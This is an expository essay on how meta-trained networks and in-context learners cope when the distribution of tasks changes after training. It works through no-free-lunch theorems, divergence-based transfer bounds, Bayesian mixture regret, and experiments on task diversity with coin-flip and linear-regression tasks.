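Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether neural networks can learn this kind of inference just by being trained to predict. Each task was a sequence of 0s and 1s made up of segments, and each segment had its own probability of a 1. The networks saw neither the probabilities nor the points where one segment gave way to the next. The researchers drew the probabilities from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, which favours values near 0 and 1. The switching points followed one of four patterns:

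- Regular: all segments have the same length.
- Uniform: each segment's length is a random number from 1 to the length of the sequence.
- Halving: with probability 1/2 the source switches at the midpoint of the sequence, and then each half may switch at its own midpoint in the same way, and so on.
- Fading: a switch becomes less likely the longer the current segment has lasted.

For the halving and fading patterns, efficient algorithms can compute the exact Bayesian forecast. These were the baselines, along with an oracle that was given the time of each switch and restarted its count of 0s and 1s there. The networks were a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory; an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information better; versions of both with an extra memory; and a transformer. The researchers trained each network from ten random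 starting points and tested it, with its weights fixed, on 10,000 new sequences of 256 symbols. They measured regret, which here is the total logarithmic loss above that of a forecaster given every switching point and probability.

When training and testing used the same pattern, the best run of every network came close to the exact Bayesian forecasts, except that the simple recurrent network did slightly worse on the halving pattern. On the fading pattern, every run of every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On the regular pattern, the networks learned to predict the switches and did as well as the oracle. No exact algorithm is known for the uniform pattern, but networks trained on it beat the algorithm for the fading pattern.

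These results show that a large adapter doesn't need a stable source within each task. The sources changed abruptly, sometimes after a few symbols, and the networks still forecast about as well as possible without knowing when the switches happened. The distribution over whole sequences stayed the same. The relocation argument therefore describes this experiment correctly, but the networks do seem to have gained the ability to cope with change within a task.

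Genewein and colleagues also changed the switching pattern after training. Networks trained on the fading pattern did about as well on uniform segments as the exact algorithm for the fading pattern, so they had learned its assumptions as well as its accuracy. Networks trained on the halving pattern did slightly better on uniform segments than the exact algorithm for halving. But the more closely a network matched that algorithm on the halving pattern, the less robust it tended to be to the change. Better meta-training can therefore make an adapter more dependent on Q.

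Longer sequences had a similar effect. The networks had trained on sequences of 256 symbols, and the researchers tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Their forecasts grew worse with length but did not collapse, and those of the two kinds of LSTM worsened least. One test sequence had 512 symbols and no switches. The LSTM's forecasts were worst relative to the exact algorithm's around symbols 128 and 384. Symbol 128 is the midpoint of a training sequence, so it was the most likely place for a switch during training. The transformer had trouble from symbol 256 onward, where its training sequences had ended.

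Later work extends the positive result beyond 0s and 1s. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), the task is to predict the outputs of a linear function that changes at an unknown point, and trained transformers matched the theoretically optimal baselines. The network size needed in the paper's constructions depends on how much information the network gets about the timing of the change. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers repeated choices among options whose payoffs drift. If the total drift is bounded, a suitably trained transformer can keep its total regret over T rounds to the order of T^(2/3), the best possible rate. Ignoring constants, average regret would be 0.1 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million. The guarantee also requires a large enough network and varied enough training tasks.

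### Training on one distribution and using another

If the distribution of tasks changes from Q to Q′, the damage depends on how the two differ. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) extends the theory of task environments to this case, with the example of a health app meta-trained on one population and released to another. Its theorems bound the gap between an adapter's average loss in training and its average loss in use.

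The limit on the gap has three parts. The first reflects how much the adapter depends on the particular tasks it was trained on, and it should shrink as the number of tasks grows. The second reflects how much the learner's answer to a single task depends on the particular examples it saw, and it should shrink as the number of examples grows. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the old and new environments. It is the average, over data sets from the old environment, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each data set is there than in the new one. More data from the old environment does not remove this part. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the limit approaches √(D/2) as tasks and examples increase.

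The theorem assumes that the tasks are independent, that the examples within each task are independent draws from one source, and that extreme losses are rare (which is automatic if losses are bounded). It also assumes that any data set that can occur in training can also occur in use, but the new environment may contain tasks that the old one lacked.

We can check what the remaining term means by applying it to the two mints, with squared error as the loss and many tosses per coin. For an adapter trained at the mixed mint and used on near-fair coins, D approaches 4.26 and the bound on the gap approaches 1.46. No loss can exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this case. The actual gap is about 0.07, and it exists only because near-fair coins are harder to predict. For an adapter trained on near-fair coins and used at the mixed mint, D approaches 0.80 and the bound approaches 0.63.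 The bound is looser for the change of mint that did little harm in the earlier table than for the one that did a lot, because D measures how unusual the old data would be in the new environment, whereas the harm depends more on how unusual the new tasks would have been in the old one.

Jose and colleagues prove a second bound, also containing D, on how much worse the chosen adapter is than the best available one for the new environment. In the coin example, this shortfall disappears as the tosses accumulate, even though D remains. The permanent term therefore limits what this theorem can guarantee but doesn't prove that any damage is permanent. If some training tasks come from the new environment, giving them more weight reduces the term, but the adapter then depends more on what may be a small number of tasks.

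A more favourable result requires Q to cover the new tasks. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, measure distance by the chi-squared divergence χ². This is one less than the average, over tasks drawn from Q, of the squared ratio of a task's probability under Q′ to its probability under Q. If Q′ draws evenly from a tenth of Q's tasks, the ratio is 10 for those tasks and 0 for the rest, so χ² is 9. If Q′ contains tasks that Q lacks, χ² is infinite. From the mixed mint to the near-fair mint, χ² is about 1.5. In the other direction it is infinite, even though both mints can make every bias, because the near-fair mint makes strongly biased coins so rarely. χ² fits the harm in the coin example better than D does.

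Ma and colleagues start from an inequality of the following form:

excess error on Q′ ≤ 4R √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2 × (error of the ideal adapter on Q′)

Excess error is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the best prediction possible for someone who knows the task. R is a limit on the size of the correct answers. The ideal adapter is the exact Bayesian one for Q, and E is how far the trained network falls short of it on tasks from Q. The distance between Q and Q′ appears only in the first term, where it multiplies E. Training a larger network on more tasks can make E as small as desired, but if χ² + 1 is a hundred times larger, E must be a hundred times smaller to keep the first term the same.

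The second term depends on how well the ideal adapter learns each new task, and Ma and colleagues prove a bound on this for functions of varying smoothness. The training tasks mix several levels of smoothness, and the network isn't told which level a new task has. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β, the excess error after n examples is at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β + d)), so the bound falls faster for smoother functions. With one input and smoothness 2, ten times as many examples divide the bound by about 6.3. The same rate holds for every Q′ whose χ² from the training tasks of that smoothness is below a chosen limit, and the constant doesn't depend on that limit. Under a slightly stronger condition on Q′, even a method that knew Q′ fully could not achieve a faster rate.

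The theorem assumes that the functions are bounded, the noise is normally distributed, and the inputs come from the same distribution in every task. The network must also be large enough and train on enough tasks, and both requirements grow with the limit on χ². Ma and colleagues don't say how large is enough, and they note that a real network may still need retraining if it is too small, the change is large, or Q′ contains new tasks. In their simulations, a transformer received 30 examples of each function, and its error was about the same with and without a change in the distribution. A method with an optimal rate can still make large errors on small samples, as the mixed-mint adapter did after three tosses of a near-fair coin.

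If Q covers the new tasks but χ² is large or infinite, an ideal Bayesian adapter still has a guarantee on each task. As Genewein and colleagues explain, if training gave a task weight w, the adapter's total logarithmic loss on that task is at most log(1/w) more than that of a forecaster who knew the task from the start. For a weight of one in a million, this is about 20 bits in total, or 0.02 bits per observation over a thousand observations. If w is zero, there is no guarantee. A wrong prior that covers the task therefore adds a limited amount to the total loss, but nearly all of it may fall on the first few observations.

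Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, found a similar pattern in a simplified transformer that predicts the outputs of linear functions. Each task has its own coefficients, which the network must infer from the examples in its context. They set the network's weights to approximate the best Bayesian method for the training distribution. These weights contain the matrix

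(C + (σ²/l) · S⁻¹)⁻¹

C is the covariance of the training inputs, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. S is the covariance of the coefficients across training tasks, σ² is the variance of the noise, and l is roughly the number of examples in the context. S describes part of Q, and its contribution is divided by l, so a change in the distribution of coefficients after training causes noticeable error mainly when the context is short. The same is true of a change in the amount of noise. The analysis assumes normally distributed inputs and coefficients whose variances are neither extremely large nor close to zero, and it lets the number of inputs grow along with the number of examples.

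C isn't divided by l, so a change in the covariance of the inputs still hurts performance when the context is long. Ordinary Bayesian regression would use the examples in the context to correct for the change, but this network relies on the covariance stored in its weights. Demir and Doğan were able to restore most of the lost performance by adjusting the attention temperature, which controls how strongly the network concentrates on particular examples, but choosing the right setting requires knowing how the inputs have changed. All the training tasks had the same input covariance, so on those tasks a network loses almost nothing by storing it instead of estimating it each time.

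## No-free-lunch theorems applied to a distribution over tasks

Every guarantee so far has assumed something about how new tasks relate to old ones. The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such assumption is unavoidable. David Wolpert published the best known of them in 1996 and reviews it in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). If every function from inputs to labels is weighted equally, all learners have the same average error on inputs they haven't seen. The theorem excludes inputs in the training data because a learner could memorise their labels.

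A domain with two inputs, a and b, and two labels, 0 and 1, is enough to show why. There are four functions, written 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the label at a first. A learner sees the label at a and predicts the label at b. If it doesn't guess at random, it must follow one of four rules.

| Prediction at b | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 1/2 |
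| Always 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| Copy the label at a | right | wrong | wrong | right | 1/2 |
| Flip the label at a | wrong | right | right | wrong | 1/2 |

The result also holds for larger domains. For any input x that the learner has not seen, we can pair each function with the one that differs from it only at x. Both functions in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction at x for both and is right about exactly one. Its error at x therefore averages 1/2 across all functions, and the same holds for every other unseen input.

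This version measures loss by the number of errors. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the result need not hold for other losses. With squared error, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 on every function, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2. Learners can then differ in average loss, but none does better than one that ignores the data and always forecasts 1/2.

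### All sequences of tasks

A meta-learner is given complete past tasks and part of a new one. We can treat the sequence of tasks as one function whose inputs are pairs, such as "task 3, input b". The past tasks are then ordinary training data, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies unchanged. For each sequence and each unseen label in the new task, another sequence differs only in that label. If we weight all sequences equally, every meta-learner has an average error of 1/2 on the new task's unseen labels, however many tasks it has been given.

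(Wolpert's theorem is about functions, and this extension to tasks is a reconstruction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with the same structure, in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 ways of predicting from the days before. Each way is right every day in one history and wrong every day in another. It makes one mistake in three histories and two mistakes in the remaining three.)

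Now suppose each task is one of the four functions. Of ten past tasks, five were 00 and five were 11, so the two labels always agreed. In a new task, the label at a is known to be 1. How likely is the label at b to be 1?

If all sequences of eleven tasks are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. There are about 4.2 million such sequences, and only four of them begin with these ten tasks. Two of the four have label 1 at a in the last task, and one of those two has label 1 at b.

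Suppose instead that every task is an independent draw from one unknown Q, and that all Qs are equally likely beforehand. For coins, the corresponding assumption gave a forecast of (k + 1)/(n + 2). With four possible outcomes, the probability of a function that has appeared k times in n tasks is (k + 1)/(n + 4), which gives 6/14 for 11 and 1/14 for 10. The label at a has ruled out the other two functions, so the probability of label 1 at b is 6/7.

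The first assumption is equivalent to drawing every task independently from a fixed Q that gives each function a probability of exactly 1/4, although it may look like no assumption at all. Past tasks are useless because the assumption already specifies Q, which leaves nothing to learn about it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who said that such an assumption amounts to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". A stable Q is therefore not enough for meta-learning to help. Q must also be unknown at first and favour some functions over others in a way that helps to predict the missing label.

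The second assumption shifts probability towards regular sequences. It makes the ten tasks in the example, in that order, about 15 times as likely as the first assumption does, and makes a particular sequence with three 00s, two 01s, two 10s and three 11s only about a seventh as likely. The figure of 6/7 also depends on treating all Qs as equally likely. A learner that starts out fairly sure that Q gives every type the same probability, as if it had already seen ten tasks of each type, would get only 3/5. Wolpert, in a dispute with Gerhard Schurz, objects to priors that treat all frequencies as equally likely, because statistical physics succeeds by treating all patterns as equally likely. But the success of that assumption for the states of particles is little reason to expect flu seasons or texts to lack regularities.

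### What the learner gains and risks

If labels keep agreeing, a forecast of 6/7 has a logarithmic loss of 0.22 bits on the new task, compared with 1 bit for a forecast of 1/2. If tasks instead come from a distribution Q′ in which the labels always disagree, the same forecast has a loss of 2.81 bits. A learner that must choose one label would be wrong on every task from Q′, whereas a coin flip would be wrong on half.

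Recovery can be slow. A learner that keeps counting tasks, and still assumes a single Q, will predict agreement after label 1 at a until it has seen as many 10s as 11s. In the example, it needs five 10s, or about ten tasks if 01 and 10 are equally common. After a thousand past tasks, half of them 11, it needs five hundred 10s. An adapter with fixed weights that starts afresh on each task never recovers unless someone retrains it.

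In this example, the sceptic is right that the gain depends on Q staying the same. But, as with Baxter's hyper-bias, this assumption is weaker than the one it replaces, because if the past labels had always disagreed, the meta-learner would have learned to flip them. Averaged over all Qs, one past task lowers the best achievable error from 50% to 40%, and an unlimited number lowers it to 25%.

### Averaging over task distributions

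Wolpert argues that it is not enough to object to the averaging theorem by saying that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because we also have to say how their distribution differs from uniform. For example, a Q that contains only 00 and 11 is exactly as far from uniform as a Q′ that contains only 01 and 10, but copying the label at a is always right under Q and always wrong under Q′. Wolpert's reply also covers the objection in *Meta-Learning and Representation Learner* (El Bouchattaoui, 2020) that task environments are not uniform, so the theorem doesn't apply to them and meta-learning has a chance of succeeding.

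Wolpert supports this with a second theorem, which averages over all prior distributions on functions (that is, over task distributions) instead of over the functions themselves. If learner A does better than learner B on some task distributions, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. In his view, then, the theorems are a tool for finding out which assumptions a learner depends on, and they do not rest on a belief that the world follows a uniform distribution.

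The second theorem applies directly to an adapter that stays fixed while Q varies. It does not cover a meta-learner that first sees tasks from the Q on which it will be tested, as the fall in average error from 50% to 40% shows. To restore the symmetry and bring the average error back to 50%, we have to average over all distributions on whole sequences of tasks, including those in which the source changes after training in every possible way. The two averages differ only in the assumption that Q persists, so the theorems support the sceptic's account of where the gain comes from.

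The no-free-lunch theorems give much less support to the view that the gain is unlikely to last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that assuming a uniform distribution over problems amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert has not justified this assumption. Moving from functions to priors doesn't help, they say, because we can ask again why all priors should count equally. We can ask the same about distributions over task sequences. In the regress of task distributions, the defender of meta-learning had to justify one more assumption at each level. Anyone who takes the no-free-lunch average as an estimate of what will happen has the same burden.

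A sceptic doesn't need that estimate. If step 3 of the relocation argument is a claim about what can be proved, it needs only one possible counterexample, and the theorem supplies many. The theorem doesn't give step 3 this support if it is a claim about evidence. Past tasks can count against the uniform distribution as a description of the past. If each function had a probability of 1/4, ten tasks in a row with matching labels would occur about once in a thousand tries. Whether such a run is also evidence about the eleventh task depends on whether the past is a guide to the future, which is Hume's problem again.

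Wolpert also stresses that there are free lunches. His theorems equate two learners' average errors, each computed separately, but one learner may be slightly worse than the other on many functions and far better on a few. A method that chooses among predictors by their past success can also have guarantees about its performance relative to those predictors that hold for every sequence. He doesn't think such comparisons justify induction, but they do show that "no learner beats another" is true only of averages over all problems.

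### A task on which a given adapter fails

A second type of no-free-lunch theorem needs no average over problems in its conclusion. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove it for tasks with two labels. Take any learner, and let it see m examples, where m is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution of labelled inputs with two properties:

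- Some function labels every input correctly.
- With probability at least 1/7, the learner's error is at least 1/8.

Another learner, which always outputs the correct function, makes no errors on this task. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) provides a computer-checked version of the theorem.

The proof reuses the pairing argument on all possible labellings of 2m equally likely inputs. The learner sees at most m of the inputs, so at least half remain unseen, and its error on those averages 1/2 over all labellings. Its total error therefore averages at least 1/4, so at least one labelling must give an expected error of at least 1/4. For that labelling, the error is 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7. Error can't exceed 1, so a lower probability would put the expected error below 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

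A finished adapter is a fixed procedure, so it is a learner in this sense. The theorem applies to it however it was produced, even by training on a billion tasks. *Neuromodulated Meta-Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem for any meta-learning model, with the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7.

Wang and colleagues take the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to let a network use different neurons for different tasks. They also compared five network designs on four sets of image tasks. With one common meta-learning method, the smallest network was the most accurate on handwritten characters, at 86.2%, and a much larger one was the most accurate on a set of colour photographs, at 43.4%. The differences were small, and all the versions they tried on those photographs scored between 42.5% and 43.4%. The experiment supports the claim that no one design is best everywhere, but the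 theorem does not favour flexible networks in particular. A network that selects its neurons by a trained rule is also a fixed procedure from examples to predictions, so it too fails on some task. The same is true of the recency heuristic once we restate the theorem for forecasting, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer simple rules to adapters.

The theorem shows that a bad labelling exists, but not that Q or any likely Q′ would produce it. A task with 1,000 possible inputs can be labelled in about 10³⁰¹ ways, nearly all of them patternless.

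A learner can also do well on a large class of tasks without assuming anything about Q. Suppose it has a list of a million functions on those 1,000 inputs. After seeing 120 random examples, it picks any function on the list that fits them all. A function with an error above 1/8 fits each example with a probability below 7/8, so the chance that it fits all 120 is less than one in nine million. Across the million functions, the chance that any such function fits all 120 is at most about 11%. If the correct function is on the list, the learner has an error of at most 1/8 with a probability of at least 89%.

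This holds for every function on the list, so the task distribution can change from Q to any Q′ whose tasks are all on the list. (The calculation assumes noise-free labels and test inputs that come from the same source as the examples.) The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, but this learner fails only on tasks outside its list. The theorem thus shows that an adapter must depend on some restriction on its tasks. Step 4 names one such restriction, the persistence of Q, but a weaker one can be enough.

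### Supplying a model for each use

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner can succeed everywhere on data alone, but they think most standard methods are better seen as taking both data and a model that the user chooses for each problem. Bayesian updating needs a prior, and a method that picks the best-fitting function needs a set of functions to pick from. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it is given. If the user has reason to believe the model, that is a reason to rely on the result.

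The same argument applies to cross-validation, which tries several learners on held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest error. Wolpert shows that under some priors, cross-validation does worse than random guessing, while anti-cross-validation, which keeps the learner with the highest error, does better. The outer loop of meta-training resembles cross-validation because it favours whatever had low loss on past tasks. In the four-function example, it would keep the copying rule, which made no mistakes, while an outer loop that favoured high loss would keep the flipping rule, which made ten.

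For choosing the best performer from a finite set, Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a bound that we can apply to adapters by letting tasks take the place of examples. If there are M candidates and n independent past tasks from one Q, and the loss on each task lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best by at most

√(ln M / (2n))

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 tasks, this is about 0.019. An outer loop that chose the candidate with the highest past loss would end up equally close to the worst candidate. The bound holds for every Q, including the uniform one. This doesn't contradict Wolpert, because under the uniform Q the best and worst candidates both have an error of about 1/2, so the choice between them makes no difference. When the candidates' errors differ appreciably under Q, and Q stays the same, choosing by low past loss is the better policy.

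This is a good defence of meta-training as a method. Its users supply a family of possible adapters and a collection of past tasks, and they can supply others next time. It is a weaker defence of the finished adapter, whose model is already in its weights. Someone who applies a trained flu forecaster to a new region gives it data and nothing else. (The user of a language model can do a little more, for example by stating in the prompt that the labels are reversed. That helps only if training has taught the model to use such statements.)

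Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that deep learning does not clearly separate method from model. A large network can represent almost any function, so we learn little about its bias from the set of functions it can represent. The bias also comes from the training algorithm, which tends to find simple solutions.

Their guarantees also assume that the data are independent draws from one source, which they say can be relaxed to a stationary source, "but not much beyond". In meta-learning, the examples are tasks and the source is Q. They therefore accept step 4 as a claim about what the theorems require, but reject the conclusion that all learners are equally unjustified. They add that anyone who keeps asking for the justification of a model will soon reach assumptions that did not come from machine learning. Meta-learning postpones that point by one level, because the adapter's model came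 from machine learning, but the belief that Q will persist usually did not.

### Recommending an algorithm for each task

Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, study a meta-learner that chooses from a finite set of algorithms for each new task. They ask when such a meta-learner can, in some sense, "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem. They assume that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed "meta-distribution", Q, and that the meta-learner has seen enough tasks to know Q perfectly. They compare four strategies, from random choice to the optimal one, and work out when each is optimal. They measure the problem's complexity by the size of the smallest group of complementary algorithms.

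The four functions show why complementary algorithms matter. Suppose the algorithms are copying and flipping. If Q contains only 00 and 11, copying is always right, so there is no need to choose an algorithm for each task. If Q contains only 00 and 10, in equal shares, copying and flipping are each wrong half the time, but a meta-learner that copies when the value at a is 0 and flips when it is 1 is always right. Under the uniform Q, no way of choosing between them is right more than half the time on average.

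So a meta-learner can beat each of its algorithms if Q has the right structure. This is a real gain, but Liu and Guyon's setting assumes everything the sceptic questions, because new tasks come from the same Q and the meta-learner is given Q in advance. If new tasks instead come from a Q′ that contains only 01 and 11, the meta-learner that was never wrong under Q is wrong every time, while copying and flipping are each still right on half the tasks if the two functions are equally common.

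### Real problems as compressible ones

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that uniform averages over problems are irrelevant because real data are highly compressible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. Almost all random data are nearly incompressible: at most one in 512 random bit strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. A uniform average therefore consists almost entirely of problems without usable patterns.

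They prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own on this basis. If the labels in a large data set are random, with high probability no classifier of limited size can fit even the training labels much better than chance. For most of the real tables and image collections they tested, trained networks compressed the labels far below the length that random labels would need. An earlier paper, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), had already shown that a prior favouring simple explanations yields a free lunch, though its algorithms are computable only in the limit.

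Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks share this preference for simplicity:

- They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although the tables had no spatial structure.
- They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer.
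- They generated sequences of ten bits from language models with random weights, before any training. Simple, repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones.

A learner that prefers simple functions may cope with the change from Q to Q′ if both consist of simple functions. The image networks are encouraging because their designers built them for a very different type of data. But those networks were trained afresh on each table, so they carried over the bias of their design, not the prior of a finished adapter. Meta-training can narrow a broad bias, as it did for the adapter from the near-fair mint, but it doesn't always. GPT-2 preferred simple sequences more strongly after training than before.

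Compressibility doesn't by itself make Q persist. "The labels always agree" and "the labels always disagree" are about equally short, so switching from one to the other keeps every task as simple as before but makes a copying adapter wrong each time. A defender of meta-learning can reply that the preference for simplicity should apply to the whole sequence of tasks. "The labels agree until task 700 and disagree afterwards" is longer than "the labels always agree" because it must specify when the change happens. Picking one of a thousand possible times takes about ten bits. If each extra bit halves a rule's prior weight, a change at any particular time gets at most about a thousandth of the weight of no change.

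This is a reason to expect Q to last through the next task, but a much weaker reason to expect it to last through the next thousand, because the thousand rules in which Q changes could together weigh nearly as much as the one in which it doesn't. The weights also depend on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for "agree until task 700" would make that rule short. Goldblum and colleagues measured the compressibility of separate data sets, but this reply also requires the order in which tasks arrive to be compressible.

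## Tasks that training made improbable or left out

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every adapter fails on some task, but not which tasks or how badly. For an adapter that follows Bayes' rule, a short calculation shows that the failure adds at most log(1/w) to its loss, where w is the weight that training gave to the task.

### What an improbable task costs

Suppose a mint makes 999 fair coins for every coin with two heads. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, describe what training with logarithmic loss leads to in such a case. The best possible adapter gives each sequence of tosses x the probability with which it turns up in training:

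ξ(x) = Σ w_τ P_τ(x)

Here w_τ is the share of training sequences that come from task τ, and P_τ(x) is the probability that task τ produces x. An adapter with these probabilities behaves as if it started with the weights w_τ and revised them by Bayes' rule after every toss. Many researchers think in-context learning in language models approximates this kind of inference over the tasks in the training data.

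No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term, w · P(x). Taking logarithms gives

log₂ 1/ξ(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P(x) + log₂ 1/w

The left side is the adapter's total loss in bits, and log₂ 1/P(x) is the loss of a forecaster who knew the task from the start. The adapter therefore loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that forecaster on any sequence, however long.

For the two-headed coin, w is 1/1000 and the limit is about 10 bits. The adapter loses nearly a full bit on each of the first few heads because it assigns a high probability to the coin being fair. After ten heads in a row, it assigns about equal probability to both kinds of coin. By then it has lost about 9 bits, and it loses less than one more on all later tosses combined.

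If the mint makes no two-headed coins, w is 0 and the loss has no limit. An adapter trained only on fair coins loses one bit on every toss of a two-headed coin. How fast the loss grows depends on how closely some training task matches the new one. At the mint that makes only coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6, the adapter soon treats a coin with p = 0.9 as a 0.6 coin and loses about a third of a bit per toss. It also treats a coin with p = 0.61 as a 0.6 coin, but loses only about 0.3 bits in a thousand tosses.

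(If the biases fill a whole range, no single bias has a positive weight, but small intervals do. At the mixed mint, n heads in a row from a two-headed coin cost log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 10 bits after a thousand tosses.)

A trained network only approximates this ideal. Li and Teng consider a network whose loss, averaged over the training tasks, exceeds the best possible by η bits per sequence. On a single task, the excess can be of the order of η/w. Suppose a network forecasts as the ideal adapter does, except that after twenty heads in a row it goes back to 50% for the next hundred tosses. Only about one training sequence in a thousand starts with twenty heads, so this flaw adds only about 0.1 bits to the average loss and would be hard to detect from that average alone. On a two-headed coin, it adds about 100 bits to the loss, ten times the limit for the ideal adapter.

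Developers who know which rare tasks matter can give them a larger share of training. If two-headed coins made up a tenth of the training tasks, the same flaw would add about 10 bits to the average loss, so the outer loop could lower the loss substantially by removing it. Li and Teng prove more generally that, for a family of tasks with a training share of λ, the extra error is at most of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ.

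### Solving tasks that were not on the training list

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that whether a trained network behaves like the ideal Bayesian adapter depends on the number of training tasks. Each task was a list of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. A transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and a noisy sum of them weighted by the task's coefficients, and had to predict the output for new inputs. The researchers fixed a list of M tasks in advance and generated every training sequence from a task on that list.

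They compared the network with two exact methods. The Bayesian method for the list gives weight only to the M listed tasks, so its estimate is always an average of them. The Bayesian method for the whole normal distribution is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the examples while pulling them towards zero.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the Bayesian method for the list of those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training on the same list made the network more like the Bayesian method below that point and more like ridge regression above it, even though the Bayesian method would still have had a lower training loss. Doubling the number of coefficients roughly doubled the turning point.

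It is debatable whether this contradicts the relocation argument. If Q is the list, the network succeeded on tasks that have zero probability under Q. If Q is the normal distribution from which the list was drawn, the network generalised from a sample of tasks to new tasks from the same distribution, as Baxter's theorem allows. On the second reading, the experiment does not show that a network can cope with a change of Q.

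The ability may also be temporary. In runs well below the turning point, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simplified network. With 10 training tasks, the loss on new tasks rises as training goes on, while with 100 it falls steadily. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a model that learns from artificial documents about different topics. Even with many tasks, the model finds a general solution first, and a specialised one eventually replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when the tasks are more varied. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above the turning point in two million training steps, but one could still occur later.

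### Linear tasks outside a cap

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, ran a stricter test by leaving a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task was again a list of coefficients, now ten of them, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which makes each task a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap of this sphere, which contains every point within a certain angle, the half-angle, of a fixed centre. A half-angle of 90 degrees gives a hemisphere, and 180 degrees gives the whole sphere.

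The researchers trained twelve transformers, one for each half-angle from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15. They gave each up to 50 examples per task and tested it on tasks at every distance from the centre of the cap. Networks trained with half-angles below about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well across the entire sphere, including the part that training had left out. When the examples contained noise, this change happened at about 135 degrees.

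An exact Bayesian adapter for the cap cannot do this. Its estimate of the coefficients is an average of points in the cap, weighted by how well they fit the examples. Let v be the centre of the cap and φ its half-angle. Every point w in the cap satisfies v · w ≥ cos φ, and so does any average of such points. A task outside the cap has v · w < cos φ, so the estimate can never reach it, however many examples arrive. (Goddard and colleagues put the estimate on the cap itself. Strictly, an average of points on the cap lies inside the sphere, but it is still on the wrong side of the boundary.)

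For a cap of 120 degrees and the task directly opposite its centre, v · w is −1, but the estimate cannot go below −0.5. The Bayesian adapter's mean squared error is therefore at least 0.25, compared with 1 for predicting zero every time. Goddard and colleagues counted a network as successful on tasks near that point if its error was below 0.04. Networks trained on enough tasks from wide caps met this threshold because they had not fitted the Bayesian solution for their training tasks. It is an open question which prior would lead to their behaviour.

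In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a training cap of 120 degrees omits only about 6% of the surface and one of 135 degrees less than 1%. The size of the omitted share doesn't explain the transition, because Goddard and colleagues found it at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a cap of 120 degrees omits 25%. Changing the network's depth from ten layers to two or three made no difference either.

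*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a partial explanation. In its mathematical model, a transformer can handle tasks that had zero probability in training if they are weighted sums of training tasks. But every task on the sphere is a weighted sum of tasks from even the narrowest cap, so this condition cannot explain the failures below 120 degrees.

The number of training tasks mattered too. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, drawn from caps with different half-angles. Networks given too few tasks learned only those tasks. Networks given many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks from that cap but not from elsewhere, while those given many tasks from a wide cap handled tasks from the whole sphere.

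In the main experiment, every training and test task was linear. Similar transitions appeared when the outputs were yes-or-no labels and when the tasks were small nonlinear functions, but the test tasks always had the same form as the training tasks, and the inputs came from the same distribution throughout. The result shows that a network can succeed even when Q does not cover the new tasks, although a Bayesian adapter needs at least that coverage. It does not show that a network trained on linear tasks can learn a task of a different form.

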